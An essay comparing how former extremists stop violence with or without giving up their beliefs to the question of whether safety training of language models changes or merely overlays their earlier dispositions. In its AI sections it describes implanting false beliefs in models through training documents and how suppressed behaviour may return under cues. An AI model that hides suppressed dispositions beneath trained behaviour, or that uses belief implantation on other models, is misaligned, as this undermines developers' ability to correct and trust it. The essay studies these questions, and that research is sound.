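# Behaviour change and belief change in extremist exit and in the retraining of AI models

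## Stopping an action and giving up a belief

Some people who leave terrorist and extremist groups stop taking part in violence but keep the views that once justified it, while others give up the views as well. Terrorism researchers call ceasing to take part *disengagement*, whatever the person still believes, and they call giving up the extremist beliefs *deradicalization*. Researchers in artificial intelligence study a similar question. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and researchers want to know whether that training changes the tendencies a model had before or hides them in most situations.

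For decades, researchers asked why people became terrorists but seldom how they stopped, because they assumed that most ended up dead or in prison. Tore Bjørgo, in *Working with Former Extremists*, describes interviewing Scandinavian neo-Nazis in the mid-1990s and finding that many had left, including some of the most committed and violent. He started the first "Exit" project for such people in Norway in 1997. He and the psychologist John Horgan later drew the distinction that most of the field now uses, between stopping extremist activity and giving up extremist beliefs.

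### Disengagement, deradicalization and desistance

Horgan (2008), in *Deradicalization or Disengagement?*, divides a terrorist's career into becoming involved, being involved and disengaging, and warns that the factors that explain one phase may explain little about another. For example, someone who joined because of a political grievance may leave because of a marriage. Leaving has a psychological side, such as disillusionment with the group's tactics, and a physical side that outsiders can observe, such as arrest, expulsion or a move to another role. The physical change can be very small. Horgan's example is a member in a support role who digs the hole for a roadside bomb that someone else will plant a few hours later.

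*Rehabilitating the Terrorists?* (Horgan and Braddock, 2010) reprints Horgan's later definitions, which keep that breadth. Disengagement means a change of role, usually with less violence, and need not involve leaving the movement. Deradicalization means a reduction in commitment and involvement to the point where the person is no longer at risk of violent activity. If a deradicalized person is by definition no longer a risk, nobody can test whether giving up extremist beliefs makes people less dangerous.

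Bjørgo and Horgan (2008), in *Leaving Terrorism Behind*, draw a more useful line between behaviour and cognition. Fink and Hearne (2008), in *Beyond Terrorism*, a conference report based on that book, follow them but add that a disengaged person must give up the aim of achieving change through violence, which is already a change of mind. Defining disengagement simply as ceasing to take part avoids both problems, and by that definition the man digging the hole has not disengaged.

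Criminologists have a separate term, *desistance*, which LaFree and Miller's *Desistance from Terrorism* (2008) defines as the prolonged or permanent cessation of criminal behaviour. According to the National Institute of Justice's *But What Does It Mean?* (2021), early work treated desistance as an event, the end of a criminal career, while newer work treats it as a process in which a person's risk of antisocial conduct declines over the years. The institute warns that a follow-up shorter than nine or ten years may miss part of this process. Unlike disengagement, desistance must last, so a member who quits in spring and rejoins in autumn has disengaged but not desisted.

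Raets (2017), in *The We in Me*, prefers to use the criminologists' term "desistance" for terrorism as well, and borrows Shadd Maruna's emphasis on maintaining crime-free behaviour despite obstacles and frustrations. Belief is not part of that definition, but some researchers think lasting desistance depends on a mental change. Spaaij (2025), in *An Evidence-Informed Theory of Change for Facilitating Disengagement from Violent Extremism*, cites Cherney and Koehler's view that people who stay out build an alternative identity and an account of themselves that justifies the exit.

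### Four combinations of action and belief

A person may or may not take part in violence, and may or may not believe in it, which gives four combinations. Believing in violence here means being convinced that the cause justifies it. Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic (2025), in *Seeing through Troubled Water*, separate this conviction from the wish for a fundamental change in society, which they regard as healthy in a democracy.

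*The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020) describes a doctor named al-Balawi, who fit two of the combinations at different times. He spent months praising jihad and suicide bombing on the internet but took no action, so he was then a non-violent believer. Jordanian intelligence officers forced him to go to Pakistan and seek contact with a jihadist leader. Militants there offered him a bomb vest, and he became a violent believer, killing several CIA officers in a suicide attack at Khost. McCauley attributes the change to the means and opportunity the militants gave him.

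The man who drove a truck into a Bastille Day crowd in Nice in 2016, killing 86 people, was close to being a violent non-believer. Investigators found that he had planned the attack for up to a year, but Bastiaens and colleagues point out that he returned to practising Islam only three months before it and showed signs of religious radicalization only in the last two weeks. A clearer case is a recruit who joins a group without wanting to fight and whom the group then pressures into an attack that goes against his beliefs.

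Horgan cites Renee Garfinkel's telephone interviews with former members of militant groups as examples of people who had given up both violence and extremist belief. The interviewees were now working for peaceful change, and some of them, particularly religious extremists, had changed their whole outlook.

Researchers usually work with scales instead of four boxes. *The Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective (ABC) Model of Violent Extremism* (Khalil, Horgan and Zeuthen, 2022) plots sympathy for violence on one axis and involvement in it on the other, so a person can move along either. McCauley and his colleague Sophia Moskalenko use two pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from neutrality through sympathy and justification to a sense of personal duty to fight. The action pyramid rises from inertia through legal activism and illegal acts to attacks on civilians. In this model, deradicalization is a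 move down the opinion pyramid, and disengagement is a move down the action pyramid.

### Why leaving does not require a change of mind

Horgan's best-known claim is that leaving terrorism "rarely implies (or even necessitates)" deradicalization. This is both a descriptive claim, that most people who leave still hold extremist views, and a causal one, that people can leave without giving those views up. He based it on interviews between 2006 and 2008 with former members of more than a dozen movements. Almost all had disengaged, but he judged that none had deradicalized, not even those who had left their group on bitter terms. *Walking Away*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk he gave on his fieldwork, counts 29 former terrorists and another 23 supporters and relatives.

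A sample of that size, made up of people willing to talk to a researcher, cannot show how common the pattern is, but a few clear cases are enough to show that some people leave without changing their minds. The interviews are less useful for judging whether they stay out, since some of the people Horgan met had left only for a time and then gone back.

People in other settings have also given up violence while keeping their beliefs. Horgan and Braddock note that the leaders of armed groups in Colombia sometimes demobilized everyone at once. Fighters returned to civilian life because they had no alternative, and some were still loyal to the group's objectives. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Disengagement or Deradicalization* reports that most people imprisoned for terrorism in Britain disengage without any deradicalization programme, though many remain sympathetic to the cause.

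Bjørgo calls the two processes linked, "but loosely linked". The small share of believers who turn violent is often cited as evidence of a loose link, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a belief can be a poor predictor of violence and still be necessary for it. Bastiaens and colleagues cite figures for Muslim Americans, of whom 8 percent say that violence in defence of Islam is sometimes justified and 0.01 percent engage in terrorism. If the belief were necessary for terrorism, all of the terrorists would come from the 8 percent. Only about one in 800 of that group would act, but removing the belief would still remove all of the terrorism.

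Better evidence comes from comparing people who did and did not act, and from people who acted first. Bastiaens and colleagues describe interviews that Jaskoski and colleagues held with 129 former radicals and extremists from twelve countries. Of the 30 who had used violence, 87 percent had supported it, and so had 76 percent of the 99 who had never used it. A separate study by Clutterbuck and Warnes looked at six British plots from 2004 to 2007. Behaviour such as seeking training or acquiring weapons appeared for everyone involved, and signs of extremist thinking for half of them at most. (Beliefs are harder to observe than weapons, so the true share may be higher.)

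Bjørgo and Horgan write that some people join a group for reasons other than ideology and adopt its ideology once inside. After leaving, some lose the ideology because they adjust their values to fit their new life, while others keep it. This is hard to reconcile with Horgan's own article, which concluded that there was no evidence that disengagement may result in deradicalization. The book's position is easier to defend because it allows for both outcomes.

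Belief is still relevant. McCauley objects to models that explain action mainly by personal incentives, citing Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down American abortion centres with letters full of fake anthrax powder. Waagner left his wife and children to do it because he felt he had to save infants. Raets reports that researchers who favour deradicalization have a more practical worry, that a militant who has changed only his behaviour may return to his old behaviour once circumstances change. She herself criticizes both camps for arguing over whether attitudes or behaviour matter more and neglecting how they are connected.

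### How training shapes a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each word that actually came next. This lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the word at position t.

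At this stage, the model learns by predicting text, and nobody writes rules for it. To predict chemistry textbooks and abusive forum threads well, it has to learn some chemistry and some of the ways people abuse each other. The resulting model, called a base model, will continue either kind of text.

*Fine-tuning* continues adjusting the weights on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as several thousand examples of an assistant answering questions politely. *Safety training* is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, human raters or another model score them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

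In retraining, the score usually depends on the model's output. A rater can reward a refusal without knowing what inside the network produced it, so two models that refuse for different internal reasons earn the same score. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list the difficulty of assuring safety through fine-tuning as one of 18 challenges. Under that heading, they ask how fine-tuning changes a pretrained model and warn that training against bad outputs may encourage only superficial improvement.

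### What "disposition" and "belief" mean for a model

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain range of situations. It can exist without being displayed, as glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf and a model can be disposed to flatter users even while it sorts a spreadsheet. Calling something a disposition doesn't imply feelings or convictions. For a language model, the situation is mostly the prompt, and the tendency is the probability of a certain kind of response. Any set of test prompts therefore covers only some of the situations relevant to a disposition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) locates a model's standing representations in its weights, which stay fixed between conversations, and its momentary ones in its activations, the temporary values the network computes in response to a prompt.

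The term "belief" is more contentious. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses narrow dispositionalism, the view that believing something consists of having the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions. On that view, software agents built on language models can have beliefs. Another theory, psychofunctionalism, defines belief by the role that an empirical science of human cognition assigns to it, which leaves open whether these agents have beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers a further objection that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in response to strong counter-evidence, which a model may be unable to do after training.

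Experiments can go ahead without settling whether models really believe anything, provided that "belief" is used in a functional sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) attributes beliefs to models only to predict their behaviour. This was not very useful for early models, which were not coherent enough, but it works well for highly capable ones. A sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

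In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give an example that shows what the functional sense requires. They trained a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A model that had learned only one answer would say 450 when asked for the baking temperature, but would otherwise be unchanged. If the claim works as a belief, the model also uses 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and the claim affects what it writes about safety rules in commercial bakeries or its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The claim also survives when a second model argues against it over several turns. Slocum and colleagues call the degree to which an implanted claim behaves in these ways *belief depth*.

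Belief change in a model is a matter of degree, because a model can pass one test of belief and fail another. After training on the falsehood that gravity follows an inverse cube law, one model used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it.

### Overlay and replacement

Suppose a base model readily continues a string of insults, and developers train it until it answers insults politely. According to the *overlay* hypothesis, the disposition to insult remains intact in the weights, and training has added a polite response that overrides it in situations like those in the training data. According to the *replacement* hypothesis, training has changed the disposition itself, so that the tendency to insult is weaker or absent wherever it used to appear. Both hypotheses predict the same polite answers on the training prompts, but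 their predictions differ in situations unlike those in the training data.

| Test | If training produced an overlay | If training produced a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts unlike the training data | The old behaviour returns on some of them | The new behaviour carries over |
| Cues associated with the old behaviour | Its rate rises sharply | Its rate hardly moves |
| A little further training, on contrary or unrelated data | The old behaviour comes back faster than a model without that history would learn it | Contrary data must teach the behaviour almost from scratch, and unrelated data does not restore it |
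| Measurements inside the network | The old pattern persists, along with something that suppresses or bypasses it | The old pattern itself has changed |

These tests give stronger evidence when the old behaviour returns than when it doesn't. A tester who never sees it may not have tried the right cue, so its absence supports replacement only as far as the search was thorough. Even a return may show only that the model still has an ability, as when it writes insults for a story's villain at a user's request, whereas the overlay hypothesis is about what the model tends to do. The same training can also change a disposition in some situations and merely cover it in others.

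## How people leave violence while keeping their views

Developers decide when to retrain a model, but people who leave an extremist group usually have to find their own way out, often over several years. What happens to their beliefs depends partly on why they leave and the obstacles they face.

### From first doubts to life afterwards

The sociologist Helen Rose Ebaugh interviewed 185 people who had left a role that once defined them, including former clergy, prostitutes and convicts. *Turning away from terrorism* (Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan, 2014) applies her account to terrorist groups. In her account, leaving starts with doubts, often a vague dissatisfaction that the person cannot explain. The person then looks for alternatives and may try one out before leaving. At a turning point, some event intensifies the dissatisfaction, and the person decides to leave. Afterwards they must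 build an identity as an "ex" among people who still see them as a member.

Reinares and Vicente (2023), in *When Terrorist Disengagement Processes Are Consistent with Previous Violent Radicalization*, interviewed a man they call Hassan, whose exit roughly followed this course. He joined a jihadist group in Melilla, a Spanish city on the North African coast, at the end of 2009 and ran a blog to win it recruits. About three years later, a university course on ancient religions led him to read the Quran as a historian would, and he stopped believing what the group taught. By then he had cut ties with his mother and all his friends. He didn't know how to get out, so he spent his days hiding in the library. In 2013 his wife reported him to the group's mosque, which expelled him after accusations of impiety. He shaved, apologized to his mother, took an office job and went back to university. (Police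 arrested him the next year, and a court convicted him of belonging to a terrorist group.)

Hassan gave up the belief before he left, so he did not leave while keeping his views. But his months in the library show that losing the belief may not be enough to make someone leave.

Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan doubt that people pass through Ebaugh's stages in order, and no study has confirmed that they do. Doubts can cause quarrels with other members, for example, which can cause more doubts. Dalgaard-Nielsen reviewed case studies of people leaving militant groups and found that some lost faith gradually and others after a single dramatic experience. *Leaving ideological groups behind* (Harris, Gringart and Drake, 2018) describes former members who came to see their group as inconsistent with who they were. They tried to manage the conflict, and eventually left and tempered their ideology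 rather than abandoning it.

### Push factors, pull factors and barriers

Researchers sort the reasons for leaving into two kinds. *Push factors* are experiences inside the group that drive a member away, such as incompetent leaders, infighting, attacks that go too far, the strain of living in secret, or exhaustion. *Pull factors* are attractions outside it, such as a job, a marriage, an amnesty or a friend with moderate views. Loss of faith in the ideology is a push factor, but only one of the seven that Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan list.

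*Barriers* that keep a dissatisfied member in the group include the years already invested, friendships with other members, and fear of reprisals or prison. Research on street gangs adds the lack of a "receiving group", meaning people outside who will take the leaver in and offer some protection.

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult put such considerations into a formula, which she first tested on friendships and romantic relationships:

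Commitment = Satisfaction − Alternatives + Investments

Satisfaction is what the person gets from the group (rewards minus drawbacks), less what they expected. Commitment is the person's likelihood of staying and their feeling of being bound to the group. Hassan's satisfaction had collapsed by 2012, but he stayed because he had few alternatives and had invested almost everything.

Belief is not a separate term in this formula. It can make membership more rewarding by giving people a sense of purpose, but other terms can outweigh it. Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan give the example of a suicide bomber who sees a young child just before detonating. Going on immediately becomes more distressing, and the bomber may walk away still believing in the cause. A meta-analysis of 52 studies with 11,582 participants supported the model, whose variables explained more than two-thirds of the variation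 in commitment. However, most research on the model concerns relationships, jobs and hobbies, which people can usually leave without risking their lives.

*Why They Leave* (Altier, Leonard Boyle and colleagues, 2017) analysed 87 autobiographies to find out how often each factor matters in terrorism. The books were all in English, dated from 1912 to 2011, and came from members of left-wing, right-wing, nationalist and religious groups (Peace Science Digest, *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*). Some writers had joined and left more than once, so the books covered 185 periods of involvement and 170 of disengagement. The researchers then compared voluntary departures with forced ones.

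The decision to leave was most closely tied to disillusionment, whether with the group's strategy and actions, its leaders, its other members or the daily work. Burnout also mattered to some extent. Pull factors played a part in some departures, but the researchers found no significant relationship between them and the decision to leave. Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the reasons leavers gave least often. Van der Heide found a similar pattern among people who left Islamic State (ISIS), where only a minority left because of outside alternatives or events at home.

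Loss of faith in the ideology played a role in 29 percent of the decisions to leave in the autobiographies. Altier (2021), in *Returning to the Fight*, uses a stricter count for almost the same people and finds that deradicalization played a "large role" in 16 percent of departures. By the first count, writers did not give lost belief as a reason for about seven in ten decisions, but they did not necessarily still believe. Someone who left after a quarrel with a commander might have stopped believing years earlier, or might do so a year later.

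Disillusionment with strategy is also a change of belief, though a narrower one. A member who decides bombing does not work may still think the cause justifies it. He has not deradicalized by the definition used here, and he might return to bombing if he came to think it worked.

These figures come only from people who left. Michael Kenney and Julie Chernov Hwang also asked people why they stayed, in 58 interviews with current and former members of al-Muhajiroun, a British group that campaigned for an Islamic state, and Jemaah Islamiyah, which carried out deadly bombings in Indonesia. According to Peace Science Digest's *Push and Pull Factors in Disengagement from Islamic Extremist Organizations*, those who left Jemaah Islamiyah faulted its leaders' mistakes and its bombing tactics but generally did not question its ideology. Some who left al-Muhajiroun, however, disagreed with the ideology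 their leaders promoted. Members who stayed in either group also had grievances but remained committed to the ideology and loyal to their leaders, so a strong belief can keep an unhappy member from leaving.

### Exit without conversion

Governments can remove a barrier to leaving without trying to change anyone's beliefs. Italy did so in 1987, when its left-wing armed groups were already in decline, with a law for prisoners who dissociated themselves from those groups. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, prisoners had to express genuine remorse, cut their links with the organization and confess all their crimes, including any they had not been convicted of. In return, they could work outside prison while serving their sentences. Many militants still at large gave themselves up to take part.

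Spain introduced its policy of "social reinsertion" in 1982, after one branch of the Basque separatist group ETA split over whether to continue the violence. Prisoners who sided with the non-violent faction could apply for early release. The policy came to cover prisoners whose crimes had not involved death or serious injury. Applicants signed a document renouncing violence, breaking with the organization, promising to obey the law and recognizing the suffering they had caused. They did not have to give up the goal of Basque independence. Hundreds of prisoners left armed groups this way while ETA's campaign continued.

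The prisoners in both schemes had decided to change before they applied, so the schemes gave them a way out but did not persuade them. Their views may also have changed, because sincere remorse is a change of attitude towards one's own acts. But a signed statement is poor evidence of sincerity. The Combating Terrorism Center says of more recent programmes that many prisoners will claim to have seen their errors if it gets them out early.

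The second man in Reinares and Vicente's study, whom they call Omar, comes closer to leaving violence while keeping his views. He belonged to a cell in Ceuta, another Spanish city in North Africa, that sent young men to fight in Syria, and he had joined because his friends, relatives and neighbours were in it. Police arrested him in 2013, and he received a ten-year sentence. After two years in prison he was still radicalized. By then, some of his friends had died in Syria and those in prison had fallen out with one another. A year later he asked to join a programme for jihadist prisoners, saying he wanted to be closer to his family and to study. A prison psychologist suggested a letter of apology, and he wrote one, but he told the interviewers, "I repent, although I shouldn't". He said he had shed no blood and so owed nobody an apology. He regretted the years his children had grown up without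 him.

Omar's case is ambiguous. He was still in prison when he gave the interview, so he had had little chance to resume his old activities. He also admitted only to taking calls from friends in Syria and commenting on videos, whereas court records show that he helped to recruit and prepare travellers. Since he played down his actions, he may have played down his beliefs too.

Reinares and Vicente conclude that people tend to leave for reasons that match their reasons for joining. Hassan joined in search of answers and left when the answers stopped convincing him, while Omar joined because his friends had and gradually left when the network broke up. Two cases chosen for their contrast can only suggest such a pattern. If it holds, people who were never drawn mainly by ideology should be the most likely to leave without changing their views.

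Sometimes a whole organization gives up violence. In July 2005 the leadership of the Provisional IRA, which had fought for decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland, ordered its units to give up their arms, but maintained in the same statement that the armed struggle had been legitimate. Martin McGuinness, a former IRA chief of staff, took one of the most senior posts in Northern Ireland's government, and the Combating Terrorism Center points out that he never went through a deradicalization programme. Nobody proposed such a programme for IRA prisoners during the conflict.

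Much less is known about what ordinary IRA members believed. The statement gives the leadership's position, and McGuinness's career shows that he was committed to conventional politics but not what he privately thought of the past. The Combating Terrorism Center cites research on prisoners, not only IRA members, who give up violence but still sympathize with their cause. Some no longer think violence is the best method, and others are no longer willing to break the law themselves. A man in a British jail said in 2006 that "the cause is a moral cause", although he had given up on violence as the way to pursue it.

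In Rusbult's terms, individuals lose little of their investment in the group when it disengages collectively. Members who stop on orders can keep their friends and their standing, and they have less reason to fear reprisals from their own side. They are also under less pressure to rethink anything, because they can tell themselves that the struggle succeeded or has moved into politics.

### How belief can follow action, or resist it

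*Cognitive dissonance*, a term the psychologist Leon Festinger introduced in 1957, is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, including thoughts about one's own behaviour. People can reduce it by changing what they do, changing one of the thoughts, deciding the conflict is unimportant, or adding a thought that reconciles the two.

A change of action can lead to a change of belief. A man who believes he has a duty to fight but has spent a year at home with his family can't undo that year, so he may find it easier to decide that the duty was never so absolute. But if he stopped fighting because he was imprisoned or because his commanders told him to, he can say he had no choice and keep the belief.

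Kurzwelly (2026), in *The Resilience of Radicalism*, supports this role for free choice by citing several experiments from the 1950s to the 1990s, in which people who argued against their own opinion changed it more when they thought they had chosen to do so. But in 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference in attitude between people who had a choice about writing an essay against their own view and people who had little choice. Those who chose to write against their own view did have different attitudes afterward from those who wrote a neutral essay. Acting against a belief may therefore still weaken it, but it is doubtful that this effect depends on feeling free to choose.

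Belief can also fade after exit because nobody nearby shares it. Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan cite James Aho's work on new religious movements, in which the typical leaver first cuts ties with the group and then finds its doctrines less and less plausible. But they also cite David Bromley, who found that people often still believe the doctrine after they leave.

Believers often explain away contrary evidence while they are still in the group. Kurzwelly interviewed 15 former extremists, drew on another 15 interviews from a Norwegian project, and identified three features that affect whether dissonance changes a person's mind: how large it is, whether it persists, and how central the threatened belief is.

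Dominik, a Polish nationalist who had harassed gay people, was badly shaken when a close relative came out to him. He dropped his hostility to homosexuality completely. But his nationalism did not rest on that hostility, so he kept the rest of his views despite the large dissonance, and he still marches with the same group.

David Saavedra spent more than twenty years in Spanish neo-Nazi organizations. On a visit to Munich he saw rowdy drunks and took them for migrants spoiling an orderly white society, until he came closer and found they were Spaniards. This challenged his core racial beliefs and troubled him for several days, but it happened only once, and he went back to his routines. When a genetic test showed that he had North African ancestry, he dismissed it as "Jewish science", an answer he could reuse against any scientific finding. Later a friend made him promise to read Marx. The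 book did not match what neo-Nazi literature said about it, and Saavedra concluded that he must be too stupid to understand it.

He left only after many such episodes had built up. The friend kept challenging him, and his comrades disapproved when he voiced doubts. He could not imagine a life outside the movement, and he came close to suicide before he entered therapy. Kurzwelly takes this as a warning against trying to break down a person's worldview before the person has somewhere to go.

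Joanna, a Polish neo-Nazi, changed much faster. On a trip to England she talked with friends of a relative, found a young man of South Asian origin intelligent and eloquent, and cut all ties with her group within weeks. The encounter contradicted a central belief, but her barriers to leaving were also low, since she was far from her comrades, her tattoos were covered, and she had kept friends outside the movement. The size and centrality of the dissonance therefore cannot by themselves explain her case.

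ISIS's loss of territory was a much more public contradiction, since the group had promised that its state would remain and expand. Massé (2020), in *Losing Mood(s)*, interviewed twelve ISIS supporters in Belgium and the Netherlands, most of them in 2018, when the group had lost much but not all of its land. Eight remained committed. Some said that returning fighters would spread the ideology more widely, two called the losses a test from God to separate true believers from hypocrites, and two dismissed reports of defeat as Western propaganda.

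The other four had distanced themselves from ISIS, but most had begun before the collapse, because of ISIS's killing of Sunni Muslims, their own prosecution, or parenthood. Even they still wanted government by Islamic law and thought that defensive jihad was permissible under certain conditions. One of them, Paul, said he had learned in prison that activism was not worth the consequences, although he still agreed with its principles.

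The eight who stayed committed had tended to build their lives around other supporters, and several had dropped out of school or broken with their families. The four who moved away had kept up their studies or careers. This fits the idea that people defend a belief harder when their identity depends on it, but the four may have kept up their studies or careers because they had never been as committed.

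### Limits of retrospective accounts

Everyone whose story Kurzwelly tells in detail has given up at least some extremist views or activity. People who never left may have had doubts just as large, central and persistent, but been better at explaining them away. To find out, researchers would have to follow members over time, starting before anyone knew who would leave. *Why They Leave* doesn't solve this problem, because it compares people who chose to leave with people who were forced out, not with people who stayed.

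Those who tell their stories are also an unusual group. *What makes a terrorist stop being a terrorist?* points out that some leavers quietly disappear while others go on television or write autobiographies, often to warn people against joining. If those who renounce their past are more willing to speak, the 29 percent figure for loss of faith is too high. But some veterans write to justify what they did, and it may be easier to blame a bad commander than to admit they believed something false. Their accounts would make the figure too low.

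Former members' memories may also be unreliable. Ebaugh warned that people looking back may give rational reasons for a decision they made emotionally. Dissonance also gives former members a motive to remember having doubted all along. Abdul, one of Massé's four, said he had warned others against ISIS from the moment it declared its state, but his online activity showed that he had supported it for a long time.

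## What former members of extremist groups and cults retain

Most research on former extremists is about why they left, but *Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) examines what happened to them afterwards. Many of the interviewees had left the US white supremacist movement and rejected its ideas, but still reacted at times as if they belonged to it. The researchers use the term *residual* for involuntary thoughts, feelings or reactions from a former identity that persist after the person has rejected it.

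### Eighty-nine former white supremacists

The 89 interviewees had belonged to the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi groups, racist skinhead groups or Christian Identity, a white supremacist religious movement. Sixty-eight were men and 21 were women, and they had spent between three and 21 years in the movement. Sixty-nine reported violent offences, and 39 had been to prison. All saw themselves as former members. Some had left more than a decade earlier, and some had changed enough to marry someone of another race or become Buddhists.

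Former members are hard to find, because most hide their past from employers, neighbours and old comrades. Simi and colleagues therefore used snowball sampling, in which interviewees refer the researchers to others. They started several separate chains, using contacts from earlier fieldwork, former members who lectured or had written books, and referrals from partner organizations. Each interview covered the person's life from childhood and lasted from four to more than eight hours. The researchers then read all 10,882 pages of transcripts line by line for recurring themes.

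Leaving was "substantially difficult" for 74 of the interviewees and "not that hard" for 15. Thirty-five explicitly described hate as an addiction, and 62 described urges to return to it or some kind of relapse. The figure of 62 combines people who felt an urge with people who acted on one, and it doesn't show how often either happened.

For some, unlearning was slow and difficult. Carter, who had lived on a paramilitary compound with daily Bible study, said it took him less than two years to learn to hate and nine years to unlearn it. For years he didn't open a Bible, because he could only read it the way the group had taught him. Others described old reactions suddenly returning, which Simi and colleagues divide into two types.

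### Momentary flashes and short relapses

In a *momentary flash*, old thoughts, feelings or bodily reactions come back, but the person doesn't necessarily do anything they regret. Teddy, a former member of the Hammerskins, a racist skinhead group, gets goose bumps when he sees a swastika in the background of a war film, even in scenes where the Germans are losing. As a skinhead, he got chills from listening to the white power band Skrewdriver. His body still reacts to the movement's symbols in much the same way, although he has rejected what they stand for.

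Alicia, a former member of the World Church of the Creator, still had snippets of white power songs come into her head years after she last played them. Brent said he could not stop listening to neo-Nazi rock, although he rejected the lyrics and was married to an African American woman. Simi and colleagues treat his listening as involuntary, but his example is less convincing because he may simply like the music, which he said was catchy and reminded him of his glory days.

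In a *situational relapse*, a former member briefly behaves as they did in the movement. Bonnie, who had recently left the movement, went back to a fast-food restaurant because it had got her son's order wrong. A worker she took to be Mexican accused her of trying to get free food and would not fetch a manager. Bonnie called her an ethnic slur, told her to get out of the country, said "white power" and gave a Nazi salute as she walked out. She was so angry that she could not remember everything she had said, and she was ashamed afterwards.

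Such episodes can happen even years after someone leaves. Jackson had left more than 15 years earlier and had built a new identity around civil rights activism. When he heard that his daughter was dating a man who was partly Hispanic, he told her that she couldn't date him because of her "bloodline". He made her cry, and it took him about half an hour to realize what he had done.

These relapses are cases of *reactivation*, the return of an old response when a cue, stress or something else triggers it. They are not reengagement, which is a return to extremist activity, because neither Bonnie nor Jackson went back to a group.

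### Automatic thinking and self-talk

Simi and colleagues explain residual using a scheme from the sociologist Paul DiMaggio, who sorts thinking along two scales. One runs from automatic (fast and unintended) to deliberate (slow and planned), and the other from "hot" (emotional) to "cold" (unemotional). Bonnie's outburst was hot and automatic, unlike filling in a tax return, which is cold and deliberate.

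A strong ideology gives members ready-made categories for people and events, so they can tell friend from enemy without stopping to think. After years of practice, these associations become automatic. Rejecting the ideology happens mostly through deliberate thought, which may leave the associations in place. On this account, a stranger's insult can set off the old reaction before a former member remembers that they no longer agree with the ideology.

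Simi and colleagues expect an extremist identity to have strong residual effects after a person leaves if it meets two conditions. It must organize most of the person's life and cut them off from outsiders, and it must be built around hatred of other groups. White supremacy met the first condition for many interviewees, whose friends, music and clothes all came from the movement. Doug, a former member, compared being a skinhead to being a surfer rather than someone who surfs now and then.

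The interviews fit this explanation but can't test it, because nobody measured how fast the reactions were or what happened in the brain. Melanie, once a member of the American Nazi Party, suggested that researchers play former members the old music and watch which parts of their brains respond. She was sure that a week of listening would bring back her old mindset. Simi and colleagues also call for brain imaging. Experiments on stress and cues test the mechanism better than interviews do.

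Many interviewees had found ways to resist these reactions, using what the researchers call *self-talk*. Darren drives a truck in New Mexico, where he says most of the other truck drivers are Mexican. He sometimes catches himself assuming that another driver has no licence and is in the country illegally, and if the man then cuts him off, he starts to get angry. He tells himself to let it go, that the man may just be having a bad day, and that he himself is "not that guy anymore". He still makes the assumption, but he stops it from leading to the rest of his old thinking.

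Teddy prays instead. He compared himself to a heroin addict who sees a bag of the drug after ten years clean, and said he had exchanged one idol for another. Simi and colleagues think his faith involves the same emotionally driven, automatic style of thinking with different content.

Self-talk had mixed results, and Bonnie showed little sign of it. The researchers suggest that Jackson recovered sooner because he had been out longer and had a new political identity. These two cases can't show whether the time or the new identity mattered more.

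*Becoming an Ex-Extremist* (DeMichele, Simi and Blee, 2025), a later study from the same research group, examines how a new identity forms. It draws on interviews with 47 former members of violent extremist groups in the US. Their role in the group had come to conflict with other roles, such as parent or spouse, and they felt shame, guilt and embarrassment as a result. Those feelings added to their doubts and made them afraid of who they might become, which helped turn them away from extremism.

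Shame may be less useful once someone has left. Fear of becoming a certain kind of person can be a reason to leave, but it doesn't give anyone a new identity. After she left, Bonnie covered the swastika tattoo on her foot whenever she went out, and she did not think she was important enough to interview. Simi and colleagues argue that people struggle more with what remains of their old identity when they have no other source of self-worth.

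### A third layer beside action and belief

Jackson had both disengaged and deradicalized, yet he reacted to his daughter's boyfriend as his former self would have. Describing what changes when someone leaves therefore requires a third layer besides action and belief. This layer, *automatic response*, is what a person feels, thinks or does before having time to reflect. *Residual* is the part of it that comes from a former identity.

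A person still holds a retained belief after thinking it over, but may reject an automatic response. Omar, the Spanish prisoner who wrote a letter of apology, still thought on reflection that he owed nobody an apology. Jackson, after reflecting, called his own reaction ignorant. Evidence and argument might change a belief, but an automatic response like Jackson's calls for a different remedy, because he already agreed with every argument against what he had said.

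A conviction and a reflex can be hard to tell apart in practice. The worker who faced Bonnie could not have known which she was hearing. Former members also have a motive to describe a view they still partly hold as an involuntary reaction. And if believing something means having the right dispositions, as some philosophers think, the distinction itself becomes less clear. A man who campaigns for civil rights for years and then panics about bloodlines has most, but not all, of the dispositions of someone who believes in equality.

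The distinction matters when outsiders try to judge whether someone has changed. In *The Digital Persistence of Violent Extremism*, Yamout (2026) proposes that technology companies look for signs that people who have left extremist movements still hold the ideology. The signs include coded symbols, contacts with known extremists, moves between platforms, and extremist imagery and culture. Yamout has not yet tested the proposal, though she plans to follow prisoners through their sentences. She also wants companies to give patterns of behaviour more weight than isolated signs. Even so, companies could mistake Brent's listening history for persistent ideology, and they would find no trace of someone who held firm extremist views but stayed off the internet.

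### How much the interviews can show

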